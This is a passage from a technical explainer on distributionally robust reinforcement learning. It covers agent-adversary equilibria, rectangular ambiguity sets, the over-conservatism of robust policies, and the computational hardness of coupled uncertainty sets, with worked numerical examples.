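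Under this assumption, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues needs about $\min\{H,1/\epsilon\}\,H^2SA/\tau^2$ samples, so a larger radius again reduces the number needed. They apply it to stock control, where a backlog above some threshold counts as a permanent failure and provides the zero that the assumption requires. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves a similar impossibility result for several agents with total variation sets.

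With a KL or chi-square set, the adversary cannot reach states that are impossible under the nominal model. States that are possible but extremely rare in training can still cause trouble, and Lu and colleagues treat them as part of the curse of support shift. Their effect appears in the KL bounds as the factor $1/p_{\min}$.

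## When do the agent and the adversary have an equilibrium?

In the robust problem the agent commits first. If the adversary had to commit first instead, the agent could fit its policy to the kernel. Moving second never hurts, so

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P)$$

Strong duality means the two sides are equal. Grand-Clément shows that, for stationary policies and a compact (closed and bounded) set, this happens exactly when a Nash equilibrium exists. If $\pi^\star$ and $P^\star$ are best responses to each other, the agent gets at least $R(\pi^\star,P^\star)$ by playing $\pi^\star$ and cannot get more against $P^\star$, so both sides equal that number and all equilibria have the same value. Conversely, if the two sides are equal, any policy that solves the left side and any kernel that solves the right side are best responses to each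 other.

### Two kernels and no equilibrium

Grand-Clément's coin-tossing example, where only one of the two actions leads to the good state and its reward of 1, has no equilibrium. Let $p$ be the probability that the first action leads to the good state and also the probability that the second leads to the bad one. The ambiguity set contains only $p=0$ and $p=1$. A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability $x$ earns

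$$R=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\bigr]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the fraction is about 4.74, which is what an agent earns if it reaches the good state in every round.

| | Only $p=0$ and $p=1$ | Every $p$ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits first, stationary policy | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Agent commits first, policy with memory | 4.29 | 2.37 |
| Adversary commits first | 4.74 | 2.37 |

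With two kernels, tossing the coin in every round earns half of 4.74. The policy with memory identifies the kernel after one toss, so it loses only half of the first round's reward of 0.9 and earns $4.74-0.45=4.29$. No policy can guarantee more, because nothing reveals the kernel before the first round, and each action is right under only one of the two kernels. If the adversary commits first, the agent knows the kernel from the start and earns 4.74. The order of moves therefore matters whether or not the agent has a memory.

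If the adversary can choose any $p$ between 0 and 1, it can commit to $p=0.5$, and both actions then lead to the good state half the time. Every policy earns 2.37 against this kernel, and memory doesn't help because neither action is better. The fair coin still guarantees 2.37, since $x=0.5$ makes the bracket equal to 0.5 for every $p$. So the coin and the kernel $p=0.5$ are best responses to each other.

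Adding the intermediate kernels differs from letting the adversary draw one of the two original kernels at random before the run, because the agent could still identify the drawn kernel in one round and earn 4.29. Under $p=0.5$, each round has a new random draw, so past rounds carry no information about the next.

### Why the standard theorems do not apply to the return

Game theory has general theorems that guarantee $\max\min=\min\max$. Von Neumann proved the first in 1928 for games with a payoff table and randomised choices. Sion's 1958 theorem covers many more games, but it requires the payoff to be quasi-concave for the maximising player, which means that the average of two policies must do at least as well as the worse of the two. The payoff must also be quasi-convex for the minimising player, which is the same condition with the roles reversed.

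The return of a Markov decision process can fail this test. Suppose the agent can leave at once for a return of 1 or go on to a second state, where a good action gives 1 and a bad action gives 0, with all returns discounted to the start. One policy always leaves, and would take the bad action if it reached the second state. Another always goes on and takes the good action, so both earn 1. Their average leaves half the time and, when it goes on, takes the good action half the time, so it earns $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$.

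The return need not be quasi-concave in the policy, because the agent's action probabilities in successive states multiply. The adversary's transition probabilities also multiply, so the return need not be quasi-convex in the kernel either. A proof of strong duality therefore cannot rely on these two properties.

### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman operator

An agent's policy is a separate choice in each state, since what it does in one state puts no limit on what it may do in another. Rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom. An ambiguity set is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

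$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s$$

A member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ gives the next-state probabilities for all the actions in state $s$. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is sa-rectangular if it also splits by action, so that $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{sa}$. It is s-rectangular if, for any two kernels in the set, every kernel that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest is also in the set. The coin-tossing example is s-rectangular because only its start state is uncertain, but it is not sa-rectangular because one number $p$ determines the probabilities for both actions.

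If the ambiguity set is s-rectangular, finding the worst kernel for a fixed stationary policy means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary is the decision maker, its actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its rewards are the negatives of the agent's. This removes the main source of the NP-hardness that can arise with a general convex set.

When both players choose, the tool is the robust Bellman operator. It takes a guess $v$ at the value of each state and returns an updated one:

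$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their updates differ by at most $\gamma d$, so exactly one value function $v^\star$ satisfies $Tv^\star=v^\star$. In the example, the value of the start state solves $v=0.9\,(0.5+0.9v)$, which gives 2.37.

The operator gives the same answer for the two-kernel set as for the full range of $p$, because the inner minimum is of a linear function and is always attained at an endpoint. So for the two-kernel set, $v^\star$ is the value of the best stationary policy, which is less than the 4.29 that a policy with memory can achieve.

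### The equilibrium theorem

If the ambiguity set is compact, convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and s-rectangular, then strong duality holds. There is also a single stationary policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, even among policies with memory. Its worst-case value is $v^\star$.

The proof applies the minimax theorem to one state at a time. With the future values fixed at $v^\star$, the sum inside the operator is linear in the action probabilities for a given kernel, and linear in the kernel for given action probabilities. Sion's theorem applies to such functions, so the max and the min can be swapped in each state without changing the value.

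Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy that attains the maximum in every state when the agent moves first, and let $P^\star$ be the kernel that attains the minimum in every state when the adversary moves first. Rectangularity guarantees that the kernel assembled from these separate choices belongs to the set. If the agent follows $\pi^\star$, no kernel can push the one-step value below $v^\star$ in any state, and repeating the step shows that no kernel can push the long-run value below it. If the adversary uses $P^\star$, no policy can get more than $v^\star$ by the same reasoning. Memory doesn't help against $P^\star$, since a fixed, known kernel is an ordinary decision problem. Hence for every policy $\pi$ and every kernel $P$ in the set,

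$$R(\pi,P^\star)\le R(\pi^\star,P^\star)\le R(\pi^\star,P)$$

Grand-Clément also gives a proof modelled on Nash's, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each player's best responses to form a convex set. The example of leaving or going on shows that they may not, since the average of two optimal policies earned only 0.75. The proof avoids this problem by allowing only policies that are optimal from every state, which excludes the policy that leaves at once but would take the bad action in the second state.

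Rectangularity is close to the weakest assumption that allows this state-by-state reasoning. Suppose the ambiguity set is compact and convex, and there are at least two states and two actions. Grand-Clément proves that if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution, then the set must be s-rectangular.

A small example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose only the first reward counts, and one number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two states. In state A, the best action gives an average reward of $1-p$. In state B, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with an average reward of $2p-1$. An agent that starts in B should refuse the gamble, because its average reward could be as low as $-1$. But if the run starts in A or B with equal probability, the agent should gamble half the time in B. Its expected reward is then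 0.25 for every $p$, because the gamble's average reward rises with $p$ while A's falls. Always refusing guarantees only 0. The right action in B therefore depends on the probability of having started in A, which a Bellman equation cannot take into account.

This game still has an equilibrium, with $p=0.5$ and a value of 0.25. Because there is only one reward, the return is linear in each player's choice, so the standard minimax theorem applies. An equilibrium can therefore exist without rectangularity, but it is not guaranteed in general, and solving the Bellman equation may not find it.

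### When the robust policy must randomise

With an sa-rectangular set, the inner minimum splits into a separate problem for each action, and the operator becomes

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

The agent compares the actions' worst-case values and takes the action with the highest, so a deterministic policy is enough. Given the future values, the adversary can choose the worst distribution for each action in advance. These distributions are also the worst against any mixture of actions, so the adversary gains nothing by seeing the policy first. Strong duality therefore holds even if the ambiguity set is not convex.

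With an s-rectangular set, a kernel that is bad for one action may have to be good for another. In the coin-tossing example, each round is a version of matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the faces match. A player whose choice is predictable always loses. An agent that always takes the first action earns nothing against $p=0$, while tossing a fair coin guarantees it 2.37. If the set were enlarged to be sa-rectangular, the adversary could send both actions to the bad state, and an agent tossing the coin would earn nothing as well.

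In each state, the agent needs to mix at most one more action than the number of free parameters the adversary has there, so two actions are enough when the only parameter is $p$. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even in small problems. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, in which the optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73.

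A randomised policy can be a best response to $P^\star$ because the actions it mixes are equally good under $P^\star$. An ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic solution as well. Here, always taking the first action is also a best response to $p=0.5$ and earns the same 2.37, but its worst-case return is 0. Solving the ordinary problem for the worst-case kernel can therefore produce a policy that is not robust at all.

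Randomising is not always acceptable. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) give the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by lottery may be illegal or unethical. If the kernel stays fixed, a deterministic agent can get some of the benefit of randomising by varying its action over time. In the coin-tossing example, alternating between the two actions guarantees about 2.12, compared with 0 for repeating one action and 2.37 for choosing by coin toss.

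### What the adversary sees before it moves

The two kinds of rectangularity can also be read as describing what the adversary knows when it chooses the next-state probabilities. An sa-rectangular adversary acts as if it sees both the state and the action. An s-rectangular adversary sees only the state, so it must choose the probabilities for all actions at once. With a general set, the adversary must choose the whole kernel without seeing either. In the game with payoffs of 50 and 100, the agent can expect only 55 if the adversary sees the action, but 75 if it doesn't.

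The choice between an s-rectangular and an sa-rectangular set depends on the application. In an inventory problem that Wang and colleagues describe, a shop orders stock and the adversary chooses the distribution of demand. An sa-rectangular adversary could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, although customers don't know what the shop ordered. An s-rectangular set lets demand depend on the stock level but not on the order. For a car at a junction, turning left and right lead to different roads, so it's reasonable to treat the errors in the two forecasts as independent, as an sa-rectangular set does.

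What each player knows also depends on its memory. A player may remember the whole history, see only the current state and the time, or see only the current state, which gives nine combinations for the two players. Wang and colleagues determined for each combination whether the Bellman equation gives the correct max-min value.

| Agent | Ambiguity set | Correct in | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
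| Randomised or deterministic | sa-rectangular | 9 of 9 | None |
| Randomised | s-rectangular, convex | 9 of 9 | None |
| Randomised | s-rectangular, not convex | 7 of 9 | The adversary sees only the state, and the agent has a memory or a clock |
| Deterministic | s-rectangular, convex or not | 6 of 9 | The same two, and an agent with memory against an adversary with only a clock |

In every exception, the agent has more memory than the adversary. It can then learn during the run and exploit an adversary that cannot adapt, which is how the agent with memory earns 4.29. Even keeping track of only the time step can help. In one of their counterexamples, the Bellman value is 1, but a policy that takes one action at the first step, the other at the second and a fixed mixture afterwards guarantees 1.2.

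The Bellman equation can give the correct value even when the agent and the adversary have no equilibrium. In the two-kernel example with both players stationary, the equation correctly gives 2.37 when the agent commits first, but the value is 4.74 when the adversary commits first. Wang and colleagues prove that strong duality holds for all nine combinations if the Bellman equation has the same solution with the max and the min swapped.

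Where memory does help, they offer a simple policy for a fixed but unknown kernel. The agent explores for about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps, estimates the kernel, and then follows the ordinary optimal policy for that estimate. If every state can be reached from every other under each kernel, the policy's shortfall per step from the best policy with memory goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This guarantee applies only in the limit, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the exploration would last 10 steps, too few to learn most kernels.

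### Average reward

The equilibrium theorem depends on discounting. Some applications instead maximise the long-run average reward. In that case, a compact, convex, s-rectangular ambiguity set does not guarantee an equilibrium, as shown by a version of the Big Match, a well-known game.

In each round the agent either waits or commits, and the adversary chooses one $p$ between 0 and 1 for the whole run. Waiting earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise, and then the next round begins. Committing is irreversible, and with probability $p$ it earns the agent 1 in that round and every later one. Otherwise the agent earns 0 forever.

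If a stationary policy commits with any positive probability per round, it will eventually commit, so the adversary can set $p=0$ and make the long-run average 0. If the policy never commits, the adversary can set $p=1$, and the average is again 0. But if the adversary has to choose $p$ first, the agent can get at least 0.5 by waiting when $p$ is small and committing when it is large. There is therefore no equilibrium in stationary policies here. An agent whose policy can depend on the round number can guarantee 0.5 by committing with probability 0.5 in the first round and never after that.

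With a discount factor of $g$ per round, the game has an equilibrium in which the agent commits with probability $(1-g)/(2-g)$ in each round. This policy guarantees the agent half of what it would get by earning 1 in every round. For $g=0.99$, the probability is 1 in 101. As $g$ approaches 1, the probability shrinks to zero, and the limiting policy never commits, so it guarantees the agent nothing. The discounted return changes smoothly with the policy, but the long-run average return jumps when a tiny probability of committing becomes zero.

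Irreversible actions cause the problem in this example. Work on average reward often rules them out by assuming ergodicity, which means that every policy keeps returning to every state.

### Adversaries that change only the rewards

If the kernel is known and only the rewards are uncertain, an equilibrium exists under much weaker conditions. In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove strong duality for average reward under ergodicity, with any compact, convex set of reward functions, and note that the argument extends to discounted reward. The set doesn't have to be rectangular, so the rewards in different states can depend on one another.

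For a fixed policy the return is linear in the rewards, so the adversary's side is simple. The difficulty is on the agent's side, where averaging two policies can give a worse one. Zeng and colleagues average how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, instead of averaging the policies themselves. If $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_2(s)$ are the long-run shares of time that policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ spend in state $s$, the blended policy is

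$$\pi_\alpha(a|s)=\frac{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a|s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)}$$

The blend's average reward is $\alpha$ times that of $\pi_1$ plus $1-\alpha$ times that of $\pi_2$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves from $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$, and its reward never falls below the lower of the two policies' rewards. Blending this way also fixes the problem in the example of leaving or going on. The policy that always leaves spends no time in the second state, so its bad action there gets no weight, and the blend earns 1 instead of 0.75.

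The path does not depend on the reward function, which is the condition that a 1995 minimax theorem by Simons requires in place of quasi-concavity, so strong duality holds. For tabular policies, a shorter proof writes the problem in terms of visit frequencies. The possible frequencies form a convex set, and the average reward is linear in the frequencies and in the rewards, so the classical minimax theorem applies. This proof fails when the adversary changes the transition kernel, because the set of possible frequencies then depends on the adversary's choice.

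The harder result concerns neural networks, where the agent chooses weights instead of probabilities. Zeng and colleagues show that suitable paths also exist among the weights if the network is large enough. Its first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, and each later layer must be narrower than the one before. They acknowledge that this is impractical when there are many states, which is when people use neural networks. The network's output layer never gives an action zero probability. If the best policy is deterministic, the network can only approach it, so the two values agree but there may be no exact equilibrium in the weights.

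The theorem applies to reward poisoning. An attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that makes its chosen policy optimal by some margin, and the agent sees only the altered rewards. To defend itself, the agent maximises its worst-case return over all the original reward functions that the attack would have turned into the one it sees. These reward functions form a compact, convex set, so the defence has the same value whichever side commits first.

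## Why are robust policies often too cautious, and what reduces the caution?

Rectangularity guarantees an equilibrium by letting the adversary choose independently in each state. This also lets the adversary combine bad conditions that could never occur together, and a policy that guards against those combinations is more cautious than it needs to be. Wang and colleagues say the adversary should be strong enough to cover changes the agent may meet in use, but not so strong that the agent prepares for unrealistic worst cases.

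Robust policies can be too cautious for three main reasons: the radius of the ambiguity set is too large, the adversary can pick the worst transitions in every state at once, or the adversary can change the dynamics at every step.

### Radius, states and steps

The radius applies at every step, so its effect grows with the length of the task. Suppose a robot must make ten moves in a row, each with a nominal success probability of 0.95. It completes the task with probability 0.60. If the adversary can lower each move's success probability by 0.05, the worst-case probability of completing the task is 0.35, and if it can lower each by 0.1, the worst case is 0.20. The standard confidence formulas tend to give a large radius, which greatly lowers the worst-case probability of success in long tasks.

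An ambiguity set can also be too large as a whole even when its radius in each state is reasonable. Suppose the return depends on 100 estimated probabilities with independent, normally distributed errors, and each error of one standard deviation changes the return by 1. A rectangular set that contains all 100 true values with probability 95% must allow errors of up to about 3.47 standard deviations in each estimate. The adversary can make every error this large in the direction that lowers the return, for a total loss of about 347. But independent errors mostly cancel, so the actual loss exceeds 16.4 only 5% of the time.

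An ellipsoid with the same 95% coverage limits the sum of the squared errors, so the errors can't all be extreme together. Its worst case is a drop of about 112. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that ellipsoids around the maximum-likelihood estimate are the smallest possible confidence sets when there is a lot of data. But an ellipsoid couples the states, so it is not rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that coupling also arises when the transition probabilities depend on shared hidden factors.

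An example from Grand-Clément with two states and no decisions shows how much the return can fall when the transition kernel may change over time. The system earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state for a step. Under one kernel every move leads to the first state, under another every move leads to the second, and the ambiguity set contains these two kernels and all their mixtures. Starting in the first state with discount factor 0.9, the return is at least 4.99 under any fixed kernel in the set. If the adversary can switch kernels at every step, it can make the system change state every time, and the return is 0.

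A rectangular adversary gets the same 0 with a fixed kernel that sends each state to the other. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can choose the kernel again at each step after seeing the state, any stationary policy's worst-case return equals its worst-case return over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original set. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest sa-rectangular set. Coupling the states therefore doesn't raise a stationary policy's worst-case return if the adversary can choose again in each state it sees.

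Zouitine and colleagues make the same point with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. A rectangular adversary can give the pendulum one mass and length at one step and completely different ones at the next. They note that the main deep-learning methods describe uncertainty with physical parameters like these, but still let the adversary choose new values at every step.

### One unknown in two states

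The example of states A and B from the discussion of equilibria gives the cost of ignoring a shared unknown exactly. The discount factor is 0, and the run starts in either state with equal probability. The better action in A earns $1-p$ on average and the other loses 1, while the gamble in B earns $2p-1$ on average, against 0 for refusing it. Let $x$ be the probability of taking the better action in A and $y$ the probability of refusing the gamble in B. The return is

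$$R=\tfrac12\bigl[x(1-p)-(1-x)\bigr]+\tfrac12(1-y)(2p-1)$$

This is linear in $p$, so the worst case is at $p=0$ or $p=1$:

$$\min_{0\le p\le1}R=\min\Bigl\{x+\tfrac{y}{2}-1,\;\tfrac{x-y}{2}\Bigr\}$$

Both terms increase with $x$, so the agent sets $x=1$. The worst-case return is then $\tfrac12\min\{y,1-y\}$, which is highest at $y=\tfrac12$. The best worst-case return is 0.25.

Now give the two states independent parameters, $p_A$ and $p_B$. The adversary wants $p_A$ to be high, because that lowers the reward in A, and $p_B$ to be low, because that makes the gamble bad. It can now have both:

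$$\min_{p_A,\,p_B}R=-\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12(1-y)=\tfrac{x+y}{2}-1$$

The agent's best choice is $x=y=1$, and the worst-case return is 0. The combination $p_A=1$, $p_B=0$ determines this policy, even though it is impossible if both states depend on the same $p$.

If there really is only one $p$, the policy that always refuses the gamble earns $(1-p)/2$, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. The policy that gambles half the time earns 0.25 for every $p$. Averaged evenly over $p$, both policies earn 0.25, so excess caution doesn't always reduce the average return. Here it lowers the guaranteed return from 0.25 to 0, because the agent gives up the hedge that the gamble offered.

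### Weaker adversaries

The mildest restriction is to replace an sa-rectangular set with an s-rectangular one, so that the adversary must choose the transitions for all actions in a state together. Ou and Bi say that this generally makes the solution less conservative. Ho and colleagues add that it typically improves the policy's performance, for example when the set comes from data. Their sets give each state a single budget $\kappa$ for deviations from the nominal probabilities $\hat p_{sa}$:

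$$\sum_a d_a(p_{sa},\hat p_{sa})\le\kappa$$

Here $d_a$ measures the deviation for action $a$. Suppose two actions both lead to next states worth 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so each has a nominal mean of 6.2. If the adversary can move 0.1 of probability for each action, the worst-case mean is 5.2 whatever the agent does. If the 0.1 is a shared budget, an agent that picks each action half the time gets a mean of at least 5.7, because a change to one action's probabilities affects only half of the agent's choices.

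The difference is much larger in another of Grand-Clément's examples, which has two states. The next state is the first one with probability $p$, whatever the current state and action. The agent bets on whether the state will stay the same or change. A bet on staying gives a reward of 0 if right and −1 if wrong, and a bet on changing gives a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The value of $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows worst-case returns with discount factor 0.9.

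| What the adversary can do | Agent's policy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Choose $p$ after seeing the state and the bet | Any | −10 |
| Choose $p$ after seeing only the state | Bet on staying with probability 2/3 | −3.33 |
| Fix one $p$ for the whole run | The same | −3.33 |
| Fix one $p$ for the whole run | Use the first transition to guess $p$ | −2.66 |

An adversary that sees the bet can make it lose every time. If the adversary sees only the state, the mixed bet loses 1/3 per step on average for every $p$. Fixing $p$ doesn't help an agent without memory any further. An agent with memory can make the mixed bet for two steps and then always bet that the next state will be the one it reached after the first step. This guess is usually right if $p$ is far from 0.5, and the worst case is $p=0.5$. The agent may therefore need memory to benefit from a less powerful adversary.

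### Factor models and limited deviations

The betting game is a simple factor model, also known as an r-rectangular set. A factor model builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared distributions $w_1,\dots,w_r$, called factors:

$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s')$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set. In a shop, one factor might be the demand pattern on a busy day and another the pattern on a quiet day. An error in a factor affects every state that uses it.

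Grand-Clément shows that this coupling often does not reduce the caution. If the rewards don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over the factor model as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. Under this condition, the adversary only has to lower the expected value of the next state, and the same version of a factor is worst in every state that uses it, so the adversary never has to trade off one state against another.

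A factor model can still help if it shrinks the ambiguity set for each state-action pair. For example, pooling data from many states to estimate a few factors may give more precise estimates than treating every pair separately. The benefit then comes from the smaller sets rather than the coupling. In the betting game, the rewards do depend on the next state, so the coupling matters, but the problem also becomes much harder to solve in general.

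Another approach, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets the adversary depart from the nominal kernel at most $k$ times in a run. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a nominal success probability of 0.9, which the adversary can lower to 0.5. The expected number of successes is 9 in the nominal model and 5 against an unrestricted adversary, but 8.2 if the adversary can intervene only twice.

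To solve such a problem, the agent adds the number $j$ of past deviations to the state. While $j<k$, the value function satisfies

$$v(s,j)=\max_a\min\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p_{sa}}\bigl[r+\gamma v(s',j)\bigr],\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[r+\gamma v(s',j+1)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The first term is the value if the adversary keeps the nominal probabilities, and the second is the value if it uses one deviation. Once $j=k$, only the first term remains. The problem has $k+1$ copies of each state, so a small $k$ adds little computation.

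A k-rectangular set generalises this idea to finite-horizon problems in which no state occurs twice in a run. The adversary's past choices determine which choices remain for any group of other states, and at most $k$ different sets of remaining choices are possible. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because past choices never affect what remains. A limit of $K$ deviations gives $k=K+1$, because what remains depends only on the number of deviations left.

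The difficulty, according to Grand-Clément, is that the agent must see the probabilities that the adversary used, not just the next state. A machine could break down under either its nominal failure rate or a raised one, so an agent that sees only the breakdown can't count how often the adversary raised the rate. Some sets are also k-rectangular only for a very large $k$, which makes the enlarged problem impractical.

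### Limits on the speed of change

Wear, weather and traffic can change the dynamics a great deal, but seldom from one moment to the next. Zouitine and colleagues describe the environment by a vector $\psi$ of physical parameters and limit how far it can move in a step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L$$

With $L=0$ the parameters never change, and with a large enough $L$ the adversary can choose them afresh at every step. If the agent can observe $\psi$, the pair $(s,\psi)$ serves as the state. The Bellman equation then works as usual, with an adversary that chooses a small change $b$ instead of a whole kernel:

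$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\|b\|\le L}\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma v(s',\psi+b)\bigr]$$

In most applications the agent can't observe the friction or mass directly, so there may be no optimal stationary policy that depends only on $s$, and the iteration may not converge. Zouitine and colleagues therefore tested three versions: the agent sees the parameters, sees the previous state and action as a clue to them, or sees only the current state.

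They trained these agents on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled from 0 to 1. With $L=0.001$, a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They compared the agents with TD3, a standard learning algorithm trained in the nominal environment, and M2TD3, a max-min version of it. They also included the method of Pinto and colleagues and domain randomisation, which trains on randomly drawn parameters and maximises the average return. The scores are averages over the five robots and ten training runs, on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

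| Training method | Worst case, slowly changing parameters | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (nominal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 (max-min) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Method of Pinto and colleagues | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 with limited change, agent sees only the state | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with limited change, agent sees the parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

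Limiting how fast the parameters could change nearly tripled M2TD3's advantage over nominal training, both on average and against slow changes. With fixed parameters, the worst-case score with this limit was about the same as M2TD3's, but these scores varied so much that the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. Results also varied by robot. On the four-legged Ant, the agent that saw only the state scored −0.06 in the worst fixed environment, against 1 for M2TD3, so it lost all the protection that max-min training had given. Knowing the parameters raised the agent's average score but lowered its worst-case score over fixed parameters.

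The method of Pinto and colleagues did worse on average than training with no adversary. Excess caution could explain this, but so could training that failed to reach a good policy, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

A robust policy isn't always worse in ordinary conditions. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) compares robust and nominal training on a pendulum whose motor command is reversed at random with probability $p$. The nominal value of $p$ was 0.10, and the ambiguity set extended to 0.25. The results are average returns over 100 episodes at each value of $p$, for each of ten training runs.

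When reversals were rarer than in the nominal model, at $p=0$ and $p=0.05$, the robust and non-robust policies earned similar returns. The robust policies' advantage grew as $p$ rose from 0.10. At 0.25, the two robust variants were ahead by 129 points (95% confidence interval 95 to 164) and 125 points (86 to 165). Within the ambiguity set, the test used exactly the kind of disturbance that the robust policies had trained for, which favours them. Even so, the experiment suggests that robust policies can give up little return if the set closely describes the real disturbance.

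### Penalties instead of hard limits

A hard limit treats every model inside the radius as equally plausible and every model outside it as impossible. In a soft-robust problem, the adversary can choose any model but pays a penalty that grows with its distance from the nominal one. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty at price $\beta$, the worst case for one transition has a closed form:

$$\min_p\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,\hat p)\Bigr\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\bigl[e^{-v/\beta}\bigr]$$

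A very high price gives back the nominal mean, and a price near zero gives the value of the worst state that the nominal model allows. For the next states worth 10, 4 and 0, a price of 29 leads the adversary to the same probabilities as a hard radius of 0.01. The two approaches differ when the stakes change:

| Values of the next states | Nominal mean | Hard radius of 0.01 | Penalty at price 29 |
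|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.617 |
| 10, 4, 0 | 6.2 | 5.62 | 5.91 |
| 100, 40, 0 | 62 | 56.2 | 35.8 |

The hard limit takes off about 9% in each row. The penalty takes off less than 1% when little is at stake and 42% when a lot is, because the adversary chooses a large deviation only if the harm outweighs the penalty. A soft-robust policy is therefore less cautious about minor choices but can be more cautious about important ones.

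The guarantee also changes, from one lower bound for every model in a set to a bound that falls with distance from $\hat p$. In the middle row, the mean under any distribution $p$ is at least $5.91-29\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,\hat p)$. Grand-Clément notes that the Kullback-Leibler penalty for a whole run splits into a term for each step, but that other penalties may not, which can make the problem hard to solve.

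The designer now has to choose a penalty weight instead of a radius. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) keeps an explicit radius, and contrasts this with earlier work that sets the trade-off with a penalty weight. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a related choice for policies whose observations an attacker can alter. Most methods add a robustness term to the training objective and fix its weight after trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead require the worst-case return to stay above a chosen level. The weight rises during training when the policy falls short of that level and drops when it does better. The designer then chooses a minimum worst-case return, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

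Replacing return with regret reduces caution in another way, since the adversary gains nothing from models in which every policy does badly.

### The price of coupling

For a general coupled set, computing the worst-case return of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless every problem in NP has one. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every node exactly once and return to its start.

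In this example, each of a network's $n$ nodes is a state. The agent has only one action, so there is no policy to choose, and it earns 1 whenever it is at the starting node. The adversary picks transition probabilities along the network's links. The probabilities out of each node sum to 1, as in any kernel. The ambiguity set also requires the probabilities into each node to sum to 1, which couples the states.

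The adversary wants the agent to return to the start as rarely as possible. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until it returns. The requirement on incoming probabilities makes the average of $\tau$ at most $n$, so

$$R=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

The first inequality holds because $\gamma^\tau$ is convex in $\tau$. The return equals the right-hand bound only if the agent always comes back after exactly $n$ steps. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can achieve this by sending the agent round it. Conversely, any kernel that achieves it is a mixture of deterministic kernels, each of which must follow a Hamiltonian cycle. With four nodes and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case return is therefore 2.91 if there is such a cycle and higher if there isn't. A fast method for computing worst-case returns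 would also be a fast way to decide whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is an NP-hard problem.

Without the requirement on incoming probabilities, the set would be s-rectangular and the computation would be easy. Even a simple coupling can make the computation hard. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy is NP-hard for factor models with a single factor if the rewards depend on the next state.

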